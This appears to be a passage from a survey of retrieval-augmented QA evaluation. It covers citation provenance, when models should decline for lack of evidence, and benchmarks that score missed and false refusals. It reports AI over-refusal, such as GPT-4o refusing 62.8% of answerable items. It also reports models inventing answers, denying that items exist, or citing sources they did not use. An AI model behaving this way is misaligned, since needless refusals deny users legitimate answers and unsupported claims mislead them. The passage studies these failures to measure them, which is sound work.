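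The objection is right for a single claim that a reader has checked against a sound source. Abbas and colleagues overstate the case when they write that a passage lacks "confirmatory power" if it agrees with a claim but did not produce it. The 2022 medal table confirms that Norway won 37 medals whether or not the model used it.

A model that looks for documents that agree with its answer may overlook retrieved evidence against it, but a model that takes its answer from one document could ignore the others just as easily.

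Wallat and colleagues argue that if a system guaranteed that it had used the cited document, readers who can't easily judge the document themselves could base their trust on its reputation. But a model can use a reputable document and misread it, so these readers would still need someone to check whether the document supports the claim. Once they knew that it did, knowing that the model had used it would add little.

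A stronger reply is that the documents may change. Suppose a hospital's rules set a dose at 10 mg, and a model has learned that figure in training. Its answers will match the rules, and its citations will pass every support check. If the hospital lowers the dose to 5 mg, a model that reads the rules will give the new figure, but one that relies on memory may still answer 10 mg and cite the new rules. A good support check would catch that error, but a provenance test could have warned the developers before the rules changed. Value substitution works much like such a test, since it changes the documents and checks whether the answer changes too. Even when the dates moved by only 2–5 years, Qwen2.5-14B kept the old value for 8.5% of claims.

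Knowing where a claim came from also helps developers fix errors. As Worledge and colleagues point out, checking a claim against outside sources does little to explain why the model made it. If a wrong dose came from an outdated document, the hospital can remove the document, but that won't help if the dose came from the model's memory.

These are stronger reasons for developers to test provenance across a whole system than to reject individual citations. Wallat and colleagues suggest that when a model answers from memory, it should either leave out the citation or name "model memory" as the source. Naming memory would help the nurse, who would know to look up the dose. Leaving out a citation that supports the claim would only make the answer harder to check, so a system would do better to cite the document and add that the answer came from memory.

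A system can add that label only if it can detect when it has relied on memory, and current detectors are not good enough. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) instead has the model list the sources that influenced its answer, then compares the list with their measured influence. It counts omissions, where the model leaves out a source that mattered, and false attributions, where it lists one that didn't. The score is one minus the average of the two error rates. A model with 40% omissions and 10% false attributions would score 0.75, while one that always listed every source would score 0.5, the same as guessing. The study reports that training on counterfactual examples makes these lists more accurate.

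## What counts as declining for lack of evidence

Chen and colleagues define negative rejection as declining to answer when none of the retrieved documents contains the required knowledge. In their test, every document is relevant to the question but lacks the answer.

The idea of declining for lack of evidence is older than RAG. SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang published in 2018, gives a model a passage and a question, and some of the questions have no answer in the passage. Models built for the test answered by copying words from the passage, so they could copy the wrong words but could not give an answer that wasn't there. A model that composes its own answers can supply a missing answer from memory, and researchers disagree about whether it should.

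In SQuAD 2.0, each question came with a passage, whereas in RAG the retriever selects the passages. Whether a RAG system should answer a given question or decline can therefore change with what the retriever returns.

### Enough information for an answer

Chen and colleagues sorted their documents by whether they contained the known answer. A system in everyday use has no answer key, so it must judge its passages another way. Joren and colleagues define sufficient context without relying on an answer key. Under their definition, passages are sufficient if some answer is plausible given the information in them. "Plausible" means that the answer is of the right kind, so the answer to a question about someone's birthplace must be a place. Passages are insufficient if their information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

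A test for entailment checks whether a particular answer follows from the passages. A test for sufficient context checks only whether the passages lead to a definite answer, which may be wrong. A forged medal table with Germany at the top is sufficient for the Olympics question, although it doesn't entail the correct answer, Norway. This may partly explain why TRUE, the NLI model used in ALCE, missed 27% of the sufficient contexts in a set of 115 human-labelled examples, even though it was given the correct answers.

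The two definitions can conflict on whether a model should decline. One question in RGB is who will direct the film *Irredeemable*, and the correct answer is Jeymes Samuel. The retrieved documents linked another director, Adam McKay, to the film without stating that he would direct it, and a model wrongly answered "Adam McKay". Suppose an older article had stated that McKay would direct. Chen and colleagues would still want a refusal, because the article doesn't contain the name Jeymes Samuel. Joren and colleagues would call the context sufficient and attribute the wrong answer to the source. Their verdict is fairer because the model could not have detected that the article was out of date.

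Passages must do more than suggest an answer, so the birthplace of Bob's mother doesn't settle where Bob was born. Passages that allow several answers must contain enough information to tell them apart. Joren and colleagues therefore reject "Ali lives in Paris" for a question about which country Ali lives in, because Ali could live in Paris, Texas, although the formal definition, read literally, would accept the passage because France is a plausible answer. They are more lenient when the question is ambiguous. If one passage describes a Mia from New York who plays basketball and another a Mia from California who plays volleyball, the context is sufficient for "What sport does Mia play?", because the model can answer for each Mia.

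Conflicting passages are harder to classify. Suppose the system retrieves both the real 2022 medal table and the forged one. Under Joren and colleagues' definition, the contradiction can make the context insufficient. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*, would have the model answer "Norway", because the correct evidence is present and they don't consider disagreement alone a reason to refuse. But their rule depends on identifying the correct table. A model that can't do that would do better to report that its sources disagree.

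Researchers also differ over passages that answer only part of a question. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) counts a question as answerable if the documents entail at least one claim in the reference answer. Under that rule, a model given only the 2018 medal table should not decline a question about the winners in both 2018 and 2022. Under Joren and colleagues' definition, the context is insufficient because the table doesn't give the 2022 winners. A reader would want the 2018 result and to be told that the 2022 result is missing, but a test that sorts replies into answers and refusals has no category for such a reply.

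### Replies that resemble declining

A model may decline because an answer could do harm, for example when someone asks how to make a poison, rather than because it lacks evidence. Testers can distinguish the two by adding a passage that contains the answer and asking again. The model should now answer only if it had declined for lack of evidence.

A model may also decline because it is unsure of its own memory, even without any retrieval. Joren and colleagues measure this uncertainty separately from whether the context is sufficient. For open models, they collect 20 answers to a question and have the model judge repeatedly whether those answers are correct. A model can be confident when its passages are insufficient, or unsure when they contain everything it needs.

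*Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) instead treats a question as unknown if the model fails to answer it correctly, even when the passages contain the answer. Declining such a question avoids a mistake, but by the usual definition it is a false refusal because the evidence was available.

Correcting a false premise is a kind of answer. If someone asks how Germany won the most medals at the 2022 Winter Olympics and the system retrieves the medal table, it should reply that Norway won the most and cite the table. A similar reply made without evidence is a premise denial, in which the model asserts that something named in the question does not exist.

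Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, give an example from the video game Minecraft. A player asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the game's wiki had no page on the item until July 2025, and the models could search only pages from March 2025 or earlier. Three models replied in three different ways:

| Type of reply | Model | What it replied |
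|---|---|---|
| Admission | Gemma 4 31B | The context doesn't contain the answer. It lists only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor, so the model would need to know if copper horse armor exists. |
| Denial | Qwen3 32B | Copper horse armor isn't a recognized item, so it provides 0 points. Golden horse armor provides 7. |
| Invention | Llama 3.3 70B | Copper horse armor provides 8 points. |

Gemma and Qwen had retrieved passages to work from. Llama had none, and when the researchers supplied some, it declined.

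Only Gemma's reply is a correct refusal. Qwen treated the item's absence from its sources as proof that it didn't exist, although the player might have been asking months after those sources were written. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro prefer the wording of an earlier paper by Kim and colleagues, "we could not verify that", which leaves open the possibility that the item exists. A player who has just picked up the armor will notice the error, but a software agent that relies on the reply may not, and the same mistake about a newly passed law could have serious consequences.

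They count a denial as a failure even if it happens to be true, because the model had no way to verify it. This is right for a wiki that people keep adding to. But absence can be good evidence when a source is complete. If an official list of every country at the 2022 Games doesn't include a particular country, a system can reasonably conclude that the country didn't take part.

A single clause can determine whether a reply admits ignorance or denies that an item exists. The instructions for the study's judge model illustrate this with an invented item, a "sculk lantern". A model that says it would need to know whether the lantern exists has admitted ignorance, while one that says it would need to know what the player means, because the block does not exist in Minecraft, has denied the premise. Most disagreements over the labels involved replies that began with the requested refusal and then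 denied that the item existed.

### Declining and answering anyway

In another invented example from those instructions, the question is how many hearts a "frosted beetroot pie" restores. The model says that the context doesn't mention the pie, then estimates 3 hearts from similar foods such as honey bottles. The judge has to label this as an answer because it gives the player a number that no source supports. In a different example, the model explains at length how to keep a furnace burning, then declines to answer the actual question, about a creature called a bubble coral golem. This counts as declining because the model doesn't offer the furnace advice as the answer.

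In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) define a hedge as a reply that acknowledges missing evidence but still gives adjacent or insufficient information. Other researchers call this partial refusal or partial abstention. Their system for answering questions about Korean policy reports hedged on seven to nine of the ten unanswerable questions in each run and never declined cleanly. The system therefore appears to decline most unanswerable questions if hedges count as refusals, but to answer almost anything if they count as answers.

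Researchers also disagree about which replies are hedges. Suppose a system replies: "The documents don't give the 2022 results. In 2018, Norway won the most medals, with 39." Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro would count this as declining, as long as the system didn't offer the 2018 result as an answer about 2022. Khoeurn and colleagues would call it a hedge, because it supplies information about an adjacent year. Song and colleagues wouldn't count it as a refusal, because they define a refusal as a message with no claims or citations.

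Khoeurn and colleagues applied their definition with a keyword rule. The rule classified a reply containing the phrase "cannot be confirmed" as a clean refusal if it was shorter than 400 characters and as a hedge if it was longer. A long explanation of what the system had searched for would count as a hedge even if it offered no substitute answer. People checked the rule's classifications of clean refusals, but nobody checked how it separated hedges from answers.

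It seems better to judge a reply by whether a reader could mistake the extra information for the answer. The 2018 result is clearly dated and can help someone decide where to look next. The 3 hearts for the beetroot pie are a guess at what the player asked about.

### The dispute over memory

Some researchers hold that a model should answer only from the retrieved passages. Li and colleagues let the model use its memory to interpret a passage, but not to supply an answer the passages lack. Song and colleagues require every claim to come from the passages and to carry a citation. The case for this standard is that readers want to know what the passages establish, and can't use them to check a claim from the model's memory. If both are true, an unsupported answer is a failure even when it is correct.

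Others hold that a model should use both its memory and the retrieved passages. In *Divide-Then-Align*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) count a question as within a RAG system's knowledge if the model can answer it from either source. The model should reply "I don't know" only when it can answer from neither. If it can answer from memory but no passage helps, Sun and colleagues consider a refusal "overly conservative" and train the model to answer. This standard assumes that users want a correct answer wherever it comes from, and that the model can tell when its memory is reliable.

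Joren and colleagues also lean this way, writing that a model would ideally answer when its passages and its memory together are enough. They call it "heavy-handed" to decline whenever the passages are insufficient, because the leading models they tested answered 35–62% of such questions correctly. But that range overstates how much the models knew, because a model could often guess the right answer to some of the questions. Some were yes-or-no questions, such as whether there would be a total eclipse in the United States that year, and another asked which of two bands had more members.

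Neither side gives credit for lucky guesses. When both the passages and the model's memory are insufficient, Sun and colleagues train the model to prefer "I don't know" even to the correct answer, to avoid encouraging speculation. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, who also allow answers from memory, likewise reject guesses by analogy. For example, a model might assume that new copper tools accept an enchantment because iron tools do. Even if it is right, it should decline, because neither the passages nor its memory establishes that the rule applies to copper.

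The choice of standard matters more for some questions than for others. Sun and colleagues retrieved three Wikipedia passages for each question in several test sets. In a trivia set, the passages lacked the answer to 4,630 questions, but Llama 2 13B could answer 1,978 of them (43%) from memory. In Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, it could answer only 105 of 1,277 such questions (8%). A model held to the passages-only standard would therefore withhold far more correct answers to trivia questions than to web searches.

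The field has no agreed default. *Purging the Gray Zone* describes the passages-only standard as typical, while *Rethinking LLM Parametric Knowledge as Post-retrieval Confidence for Dynamic Retrieval and Reranking* (2025) describes the combined standard as typical. This makes rates of false refusal hard to compare. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro gave models one retrieved passage per question and told them to answer only from it. The models declined 33–78% of the questions that the wiki could answer, compared with 5–19% when they were also allowed to use memory. But the retrieved passage was the one the question was based on in only 46% of cases, so many of the extra refusals were probably correct by the passages-only standard.

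The combined standard is harder to apply in everyday use. Sun and colleagues determine whether a model can answer a question from memory by running it several times without passages and comparing the answers with a key. Without a key, as in everyday use, the model has to estimate whether its memory is reliable, and the reader has to trust that estimate. Under the passages-only standard, anyone with the question and the passages can check whether the model should have answered.

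But the passages-only standard has an unclear boundary, because reading always requires some knowledge. Joren and colleagues give the example of a question about the actress in *Claudine's Return* who played a certain role in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The passages list the film's actresses but not their roles in the sitcom, so the model has to recall which of them played the role. An actress's past roles go beyond the knowledge that any reader brings, and Joren and colleagues count the context as insufficient, but other cases will be harder to decide.

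The passages-only standard suits systems whose documents are the authority, such as a company's contracts, and subjects where facts change often. The combined standard suits a general assistant, because its users mostly want the right answer. Song and colleagues acknowledge that users of many applications expect the model to draw on what it has learned.

### A known answer that no passage contains

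The Olympics question now separates the two standards, although it didn't when Chen and colleagues wrote it. They built RGB from recent news so that models couldn't rely on memory, and without either memory or a useful passage, a model should decline by both standards. A current model has almost certainly learned the 2022 results in training. Suppose its retriever returns only pages about the 2018 Games:

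| Reply | Passages-only standard | Combined standard |
|---|---|---|
| "Norway", with no citation | Missed refusal | Correct answer |
| "Norway", citing the 2018 medal table | Missed refusal with an unfaithful citation | Correct answer with an unfaithful citation |
| "The documents don't give the 2022 results" | Correct refusal | Too cautious |

The reply that cites the 2018 table is the most misleading. Norway also won the most medals that year, so a reader who opens the source will see Norway at the top and may not notice the date.

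Under the passages-only standard, every factual claim should have a citation, so a missing one indicates a mistake. The combined standard also allows correct claims that no passage supports, which the system has to label as coming from memory. It is easier to tell that a claim needs this label when no passage supports it than when one happens to agree with the model's memory. No retrieved passage supports "Norway" as the answer for 2022, so checking the claim against all of them is enough to show that it needs the label.

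When the retrieved pages don't answer the question, a system could reply, "The pages I found cover only 2018. From memory, Norway won the most medals in 2022." For a general assistant, this seems better than a bare answer or a refusal, because readers get the answer and know that none of the retrieved pages supports it. A strict passages-only test would still mark it as a missed refusal. That would be the right verdict in a hospital, where a nurse in a hurry might act on a dose the system gave from memory, even if the system said it was from memory.

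Answering from memory is fairly safe for the Olympics question because a result from 2022 rarely changes. Li and colleagues describe a case in which it isn't safe. A model has learned which room something is in, and the retrieved notice confirms that it has moved but doesn't name the new room. Repeating the old room would be wrong by either standard, but the notice at least provides evidence that the learned answer is out of date. If the retriever had missed the notice, a model allowed to answer from memory would have had no such evidence.

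## How rejection is measured

To build RGB, Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT draft questions and answers from recent news articles and checked them by hand. They then collected ten web pages per question from Google, cut the text into chunks of up to 300 tokens, kept the 30 that best matched the question, and sorted them by whether they contained the answer. In the rejection test, a model received five documents, none of which contained the answer. RGB has 300 basic questions in English and 300 in Chinese.

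The prompt gave models a fixed sentence for declining: "I can not answer the question because of the insufficient information in documents." Chen and colleagues scored the replies in two ways. Exact match counts a reply as a refusal only if it contains that sentence. For the other score, ChatGPT acted as the judge model and looked for any sign that the reply was declining. Three of the six models had these refusal rates:

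| Model | English, exact match | English, judge model | Chinese, exact match | Chinese, judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24.67% | 45.00% | 5.33% | 43.33% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 10.33% | 41.33% | 6.33% | 36.33% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 31.00% | 35.67% | 8.67% | 25.33% |

ChatGPT's 45% and 43.33% were the highest rejection rates the judge gave any model. These rates are now only of historical interest, but the gap between the exact-match and judge scores still matters to anyone designing a test. In English, 74 of ChatGPT's 300 replies contained the set sentence, while the judge counted 135 refusals. The other 61 apparently declined in different words. Chen and colleagues conclude that models follow instructions too loosely for software to detect refusals by looking for a set sentence. The ranking also depends on the score, with Qwen-7B-Chat first in English by exact match and third by the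 judge.

The judge, ChatGPT, may have counted too many refusals, because an answer that mentions missing information but then guesses also contains a sign of declining. Khoeurn and colleagues point out that most rejection benchmarks still have only two categories. ChatGPT was also grading its own answers.

The prompt affects the rate too. When *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026) repeated the test with RGB's own setup, GPT-4o-mini declined 42.66% of the questions and GPT-3.5 declined 33%. With the default prompt of GraphRAG, a method that organises documents into a network of linked facts, GPT-4o-mini declined only 12.66%. That setup also gave the model the documents in a different form, so the prompt may not explain the whole drop.

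Models can answer questions about news from memory once they have been trained on it, so a test that relies on recent news goes out of date. *PRGB Benchmark* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses placeholders to separate what a model remembers from what it reads. It doesn't test rejection, but a rejection test could use placeholders in the same way.

### Missed and false refusals

RGB's rejection test contains only unanswerable questions, so it can't detect false refusals. If a test includes answerable questions as well, researchers can calculate two error rates:

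missed refusal rate = unanswerable questions answered ÷ all unanswerable questions

false refusal rate = answerable questions refused ÷ all answerable questions

They can also treat refusal as a detection task, in which the system tries to pick out the unanswerable questions:

refusal precision = correct refusals ÷ all refusals

refusal recall = correct refusals ÷ all unanswerable questions

Refusal F1 is the harmonic mean of this precision and recall. Suppose two systems each receive 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions:

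| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions refused | 90 | 60 |
| Answerable questions refused | 60 | 10 |
| Missed refusal rate | 10% | 40% |
| False refusal rate | 60% | 10% |
| Refusal precision | 90 ÷ 150 = 0.60 | 60 ÷ 70 = 0.86 |
| Refusal recall | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Refusal F1 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

On the unanswerable questions alone, System A looks far better. The two systems have almost the same F1, but users would find them very different because System A refuses most of the answerable questions, while System B answers 40 questions for which it has no evidence. A system that refused every question would still have an F1 of 0.67, with a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 1.

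F1 also depends on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Suppose the same systems are deployed with the same error rates and receive 900 answerable questions and 100 unanswerable ones. System A now makes 90 correct refusals and 540 false ones, so its precision falls to 0.14 and its F1 to 0.25. System B makes 60 correct refusals and 90 false ones, for a precision of 0.40 and an F1 of 0.48. F1 scores from benchmarks with different mixes are therefore not comparable. The two error rates don't depend on the mix, so a report should always include them.

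Which system is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is. On the balanced test, choosing A over B prevents 30 missed refusals and adds 50 false ones, which is worthwhile only if a missed refusal is more than 1.7 times as harmful as a false one. With nine answerable questions for every unanswerable one, A adds 450 false refusals for every 30 missed ones it prevents, so a missed refusal would have to be more than 15 times as harmful. That might be true for questions about drug doses in a hospital, but it is unlikely for a general assistant.

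Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues (2023), in *Knowing When You Don't Know*, measured both errors in 18 languages with the NoMIRACL dataset. Native speakers wrote questions after reading the opening of a Wikipedia article, then judged up to ten retrieved passages for each question. If none was relevant, the question counted as unanswerable. For example, when the question was what "AC" stands for on a calculator button, the retriever found Wikipedia's article on calculators, which doesn't explain the abbreviation. These cases resemble the failures real users encounter because nobody had to remove the answer or invent a question to create them.

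GPT-4 failed to refuse 35.5% of the unanswerable questions on average. Mixtral, an open model, failed to refuse only 17.4%, but it wrongly refused more than 40% of the answerable questions. The models only had to report whether an answer was present, so the test doesn't show what answers they would have written.

The researchers also tried four prompts on a smaller model, Mistral-7B:

| Prompt | Missed refusals | False refusals |
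|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.0% | 25.5% |
| Also tells the model it is an evaluator | 48.7% | 19.2% |
| Also repeats the instructions at the end | 55.9% | 10.3% |
| Also asks for a step-by-step explanation | 30.3% | 33.8% |

Every change to the prompt's wording reduced one error and increased the other. The two error rates add up to 64 to 68 points for all four prompts, so the wording made the model more or less cautious but not much better at telling the two kinds of question apart. If only missed refusals had been measured, the last prompt would have looked like a clear improvement.

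### Tests for particular document collections

A test based on Wikipedia is a limited guide to how well a system answers questions about a company's own documents. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) presents UAEval4RAG, software that writes unanswerable requests for any document collection. It produces six kinds: requests that lack necessary details, rest on a false assumption, make no sense, ask for an unsupported format such as a photo, raise safety concerns, or ask for something the collection doesn't contain.

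Only the last kind tests negative rejection in the usual sense. To create these requests, the software finds recent news articles on subjects the collection covers and writes a question from each. It then retrieves passages from the collection and keeps the question only if none of those passages contains the answer.

A flat refusal isn't always the best response to the other kinds. If someone asks "Is a pet allowed?" without naming a place, the system could ask where they are going. Peng and colleagues therefore report an unanswered ratio, the share of requests that the system turns down, and an acceptable ratio, the share to which it responds suitably. They combine the acceptable ratio with accuracy on answerable questions:

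joint score = 0.7 × correctness + 0.3 × acceptable ratio

With weights of 0.7 for correctness and 0.3 for the acceptable ratio, a system with a correctness of 0.80 and an acceptable ratio of 0.40 would score 0.68, and one with 0.70 and 0.60 would score 0.67. With equal weights, the second system would score higher, at 0.65 to 0.60. Peng and colleagues sensibly leave the weights to the user, but this makes a joint score hard to interpret without its two parts.

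In one set of experiments, the best prompt improved performance on unanswerable requests by about 80% with little effect on correctness. NoMIRACL's prompts produced no such gain, possibly because gibberish and requests for photos are easier to distinguish from ordinary questions than a question about a calculator button is.

*EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses 983 test items based on 491 real queries to business systems in fields such as law, medicine and energy. Each item includes detailed instructions on matters such as format and tone. In 227 items, the documents are on the right subject but don't contain enough information to answer the query. On these items, the rejection accuracy of the 13 models tested ranged from 6.6% for Qwen3-30B-Instruct to 42.7% for Claude Opus 4.5.

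Some items included explicit instructions for handling gaps or conflicts in the documents. Only two of the 13 models had a statistically significant increase in rejection accuracy on items with these instructions. This is weak evidence that instructions don't help, since the items with and without them contained different questions. Rejection accuracy also covers only the items with gaps, so the ranking favours cautious models.

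### Damaging an answerable question

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, make questions unanswerable deliberately. They began with 100 questions that all the leading models in their study could answer from a Wikipedia passage. They then used language models to alter the question or the passage according to 176 specific instructions, which cover six types of damage:

| Type of damage | Example |
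|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Bat" could mean the animal or the sports equipment |
| Contradiction | Revenue is $10 million in one place and $12 million in another |
| Missing information | The passage no longer names the chief executive |
| False premise | The question is about a company's "Mars division", which doesn't exist |
| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for a city's average income, but the passage gives two people's salaries |
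| Request for an opinion | The question asks which painting is more beautiful, but the passage gives only their sizes |

Each type comes in three intensities. At low intensity, the change introduces some uncertainty but leaves the question answerable, so refusing to answer is an error. At medium and high intensity, the model should refuse. The model gets one document per item in a set of 1,600 items and ten passages per item in another set of 1,506.

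Muhamed and colleagues used four models to write the altered items, had the same four check every item, and kept only the items that all four approved. Agreement between pairs of verifiers was poor, with a kappa between 0.061 and 0.442 on the single-document items. This is partly because the verifiers approved most items, and kappa can be low when nearly all verdicts are the same, even if the verifiers usually agree. Some models also approved their own items more often than the other models did. In one comparison, Nova-Pro approved all of its own single-document items, while the other models approved 84% of them.

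Requiring all four models to agree is a reasonable defence against a lenient verifier. A human expert checked 180 items from each set and approved 93.1% of the single-document items and 88.3% of the others. However, the requirement can't catch mistakes that all four share, and it probably removes some of the subtlest items, because verifiers are most likely to disagree on those.

The benchmark's main score, refusal accuracy, is the share of unanswerable items that a model refuses for the right reason. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best score on single-document items, 73.0%, but scored only 36.1% on multi-document items. DeepSeek-R1 had the best multi-document score, 47.4%.

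These scores are lower than the models' actual refusal rates because a refusal with the wrong reason counts as a failure. Models often gave "missing information" as the reason when the test expected another. That answer can still be reasonable, for example when a question asks for a city's average income and the passage gives two salaries. Models scored between 76% and 98% on single-document items where information really was missing, which are the type closest to negative rejection. Those scores may overstate how well the models recognize missing information, since a model that gives it as the default reason will do well on these items.

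On single documents, GPT-4o missed 4.3% of the refusals it should have made and falsely refused 62.8% of answerable items, while the smaller o4-mini missed 21.5% and falsely refused 17.8%. Elsewhere the paper reports that GPT-4o refused 88.4% of unanswerable questions, which is hard to reconcile with the 4.3% figure, but its false refusal rate shows that it was far too cautious in either case.

The answerable items are the ones with low-intensity damage, and GPT-4o had answered the undamaged originals correctly. Its 62.8% refusal rate on these items therefore shows how easily a small flaw made it refuse, and doesn't mean that it refuses most ordinary questions. Some of those flaws may have justified a refusal, because the human expert didn't approve every item.

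### When the answer key is wrong

All these scores depend on knowing whether the passages contain an answer. When researchers compare whole RAG systems, each system retrieves different passages, and labelling every combination by hand would take too long. Researchers often rely instead on retrieval benchmarks, which list the documents known to answer each question. If a system retrieves none of these "gold" documents, researchers label its context insufficient and expect it to refuse.

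*Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) gives an example of how this goes wrong. Someone asks why glucose meters detect glucose but not other sugars such as sucrose. The retriever misses the gold document but returns another containing the same passage word for word, which explains that the meter relies on an enzyme that reacts only with D-glucose. The benchmark lists the returned document as irrelevant, so under the shortcut a model fails if it answers correctly from that document and passes if it declines.

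Kochergin and Konovalov tested the shortcut of assuming that a context without a gold document lacks the answer. They used 858 questions from conversations and four retrievers that each returned five documents. A judge model, phi-4, assessed whether the documents supported the reference answer. The shortcut's precision is the share of contexts without a gold document that lacked the answer, excluding those with partial support. With the weakest retriever, 375 of these contexts lacked the answer and 173 contained it, a precision of 375 ÷ 548 = 0.68. With the second-strongest, 30 lacked it and 133 contained it, a precision of 0.18. With the strongest, precision was 0.10.

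Suppose a model using the second-strongest retriever declined all 30 questions it should have declined and answered the other 133 correctly. It would have made no mistakes, but the shortcut would give it a missed refusal rate of 133 ÷ 163, or 82%.

The shortcut gets worse as retrievers improve, partly because a good retriever rarely fails to find an answer. The number of contexts that phi-4 labeled as having no support for the answer fell from 386 with the weakest retriever to 42 with the strongest. When a strong retriever returns no gold document, it has usually found the answer elsewhere, such as in a near-copy of the gold document, another part of the same page, or a gold document for a different question in the conversation.

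The result depends on phi-4's judgments, so Kochergin and Konovalov checked them. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 250 contexts without being shown which retriever had produced them or what the shortcut's label was. By its labels, precision fell from 0.70 to 0.21, a smaller but still large decline. They also had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer the questions, and the documents that the shortcut had dismissed were clearly useful to it. When phi-4 had found the answer in a context without a gold document, Qwen3-4B answered correctly 62–67% of the time, compared with 23–30% when phi-4 had judged the documents insufficient and 1% with no documents.

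The choice of label can change a study's conclusions. Kochergin and Konovalov listed 258 comparisons that a researcher might report, such as whether one model refuses more often than another. Replacing the shortcut with phi-4's labels changed the direction or statistical significance of 75 of them. The problem is smaller in MTRAG, a benchmark whose gold passages people selected, but precision there still fell from 0.72 with the weakest retriever to 0.50 with the strongest.

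NoMIRACL largely avoids this problem because people judged every passage the models received. UAEval4RAG also checks the retrieved passages. But a test that checks passages one at a time can miss an answer that requires two of them, as in the example of Bob's birthplace. Kochergin and Konovalov recommend labelling each system's retrieved context by its content, after first checking the judge on documents from unrelated conversations. In their check, phi-4 wrongly found the answer in 4.1% of contexts, and four smaller judges did so in 7–31%.

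### Newer models

Several 2026 benchmarks test more recent models, and their results range from almost perfect refusal to frequent failure. In *FDARxBench*, Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026) gave models the official US labels of prescription drugs and asked 17,223 questions, 3,935 of them unanswerable. The leading models refused about 99% of the unanswerable questions, but GPT-5.2 also refused 20.7% of the answerable questions that needed one section of the label and 36.6% of those that needed two.

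At those rates, GPT-5.2 would make about 3,900 correct refusals and 3,300 false ones, for a refusal precision of 0.54. Its F1 of 0.70 was the lowest of the ten models. The smallest model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, had the highest F1, at 0.80.

The unanswerable questions were probably easy to recognise. Xiong and colleagues created each one by inserting a biomedical term that appears nowhere in the label, so a model could notice the problem just by searching the label for that term. The question about the calculator's AC button is harder because the retrieved article covers the right subject. The researchers acknowledge that their method may not represent the range of unanswerable questions that people ask.

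*TrustDABench* (2026) tests questions about data tables instead of retrieved passages. Even the best model at refusing, GPT-5.5, gave no valid refusal on 67% of the unanswerable tasks in one dataset and 70% in the other. The benchmark counts partial refusals as a separate category and gives them half credit in its overall score. In the first dataset, GPT-5.5 fully refused 13% of the tasks and partly refused another 20%. A test with only two categories could have reported its refusal rate as either 13% or 33%, depending on how it classified partial refusals.

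*HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 889 questions that require several steps of reasoning. One step in each question is impossible, either because nobody knows the answer or because the question contains a false premise or omits a necessary detail. The models could search an old copy of Wikipedia up to eight times, and the prompt contained no instruction to decline. A reply passed only if it declined, asked for clarification or qualified its answer for the right reason.

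The best model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, passed on 42.9% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 5 passed on 26.8% and GPT-5.4 on 25.2%. The models failed mainly because they seldom declined to answer. When they did decline, each gave the right reason, which a pass also required, at least 84.7% of the time. Xie and colleagues had switched off the models' explicit reasoning modes, which may have lowered the scores. In *EnterpriseRAG*, the rejection accuracy of one large Qwen model's reasoning version was 18.1 points higher than the standard version's.

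Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 had similar pass rates but failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 answered 72.7% of the questions as if nothing were wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 46.7%, and for another 23.3% it used up its searches without giving a final reply. Running out of searches wastes time and money but doesn't give the user an unsupported answer. All 889 questions are unanswerable, so the benchmark can't measure whether models with higher pass rates would also refuse more answerable questions.

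## Whether retrieval makes models more or less willing to decline

Without retrieved passages, a model has only its memory as a basis for answering or declining. Adding passages could make it decline more often, because the answer is visibly missing from them, or less often, because they provide material for an answer. Two studies appear to have conflicting results on which happens.

Joren and colleagues found that three leading models of 2024 declined less often with retrieved passages. Thakur and colleagues, in the Minecraft benchmark *DeclineCraft*, found that models declined correctly far more often with them:

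| Study | Model | No retrieval | One retrieval | Repeated retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joren and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% | not tested |
| Joren and colleagues | GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% | not tested |
| Joren and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% | not tested |
| *DeclineCraft* | Average across 27 models | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |

The rates measure different things. Joren and colleagues asked only questions that had answers and counted every refusal. Thakur and colleagues counted refusals only on unanswerable questions, and only if the response amounted to "I don't know."

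### When fewer refusals are an improvement

A model that doesn't know an answer is right to decline. If retrieval supplies the answer, the model should give it, so a good retriever ought to lower the refusal rate on answerable questions. The drop is harmful only where the model replaces a refusal with a wrong answer.

Gemini's 100% refusal rate comes from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time. The context was hand-picked web pages, which were sufficient for 77.4% of the questions. Gemini answered 89.1% of those correctly and 41.2% of the rest, or 78.3% overall (0.774 × 89.1 + 0.226 × 41.2). It had previously declined every question, so most of the drop in refusals was an improvement.

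The same calculation for Claude gives 64% correct answers on FreshQA, so it could have refused at most 36% of the questions. Its reported refusal rate of 52% therefore seems to come from a different dataset, and the three models' rates may not be comparable.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is easier to interpret. Joren and colleagues gave Mistral 7B questions with and without passages, and both prompts told it to reply "I don't know" if it was uncertain:

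| Question set | Passages | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musique | No | 6.6% | 29.8% | 63.6% |
| Musique | Yes | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| HotpotQA | No | 32.0% | 7.6% | 60.4% |
| HotpotQA | Yes | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |

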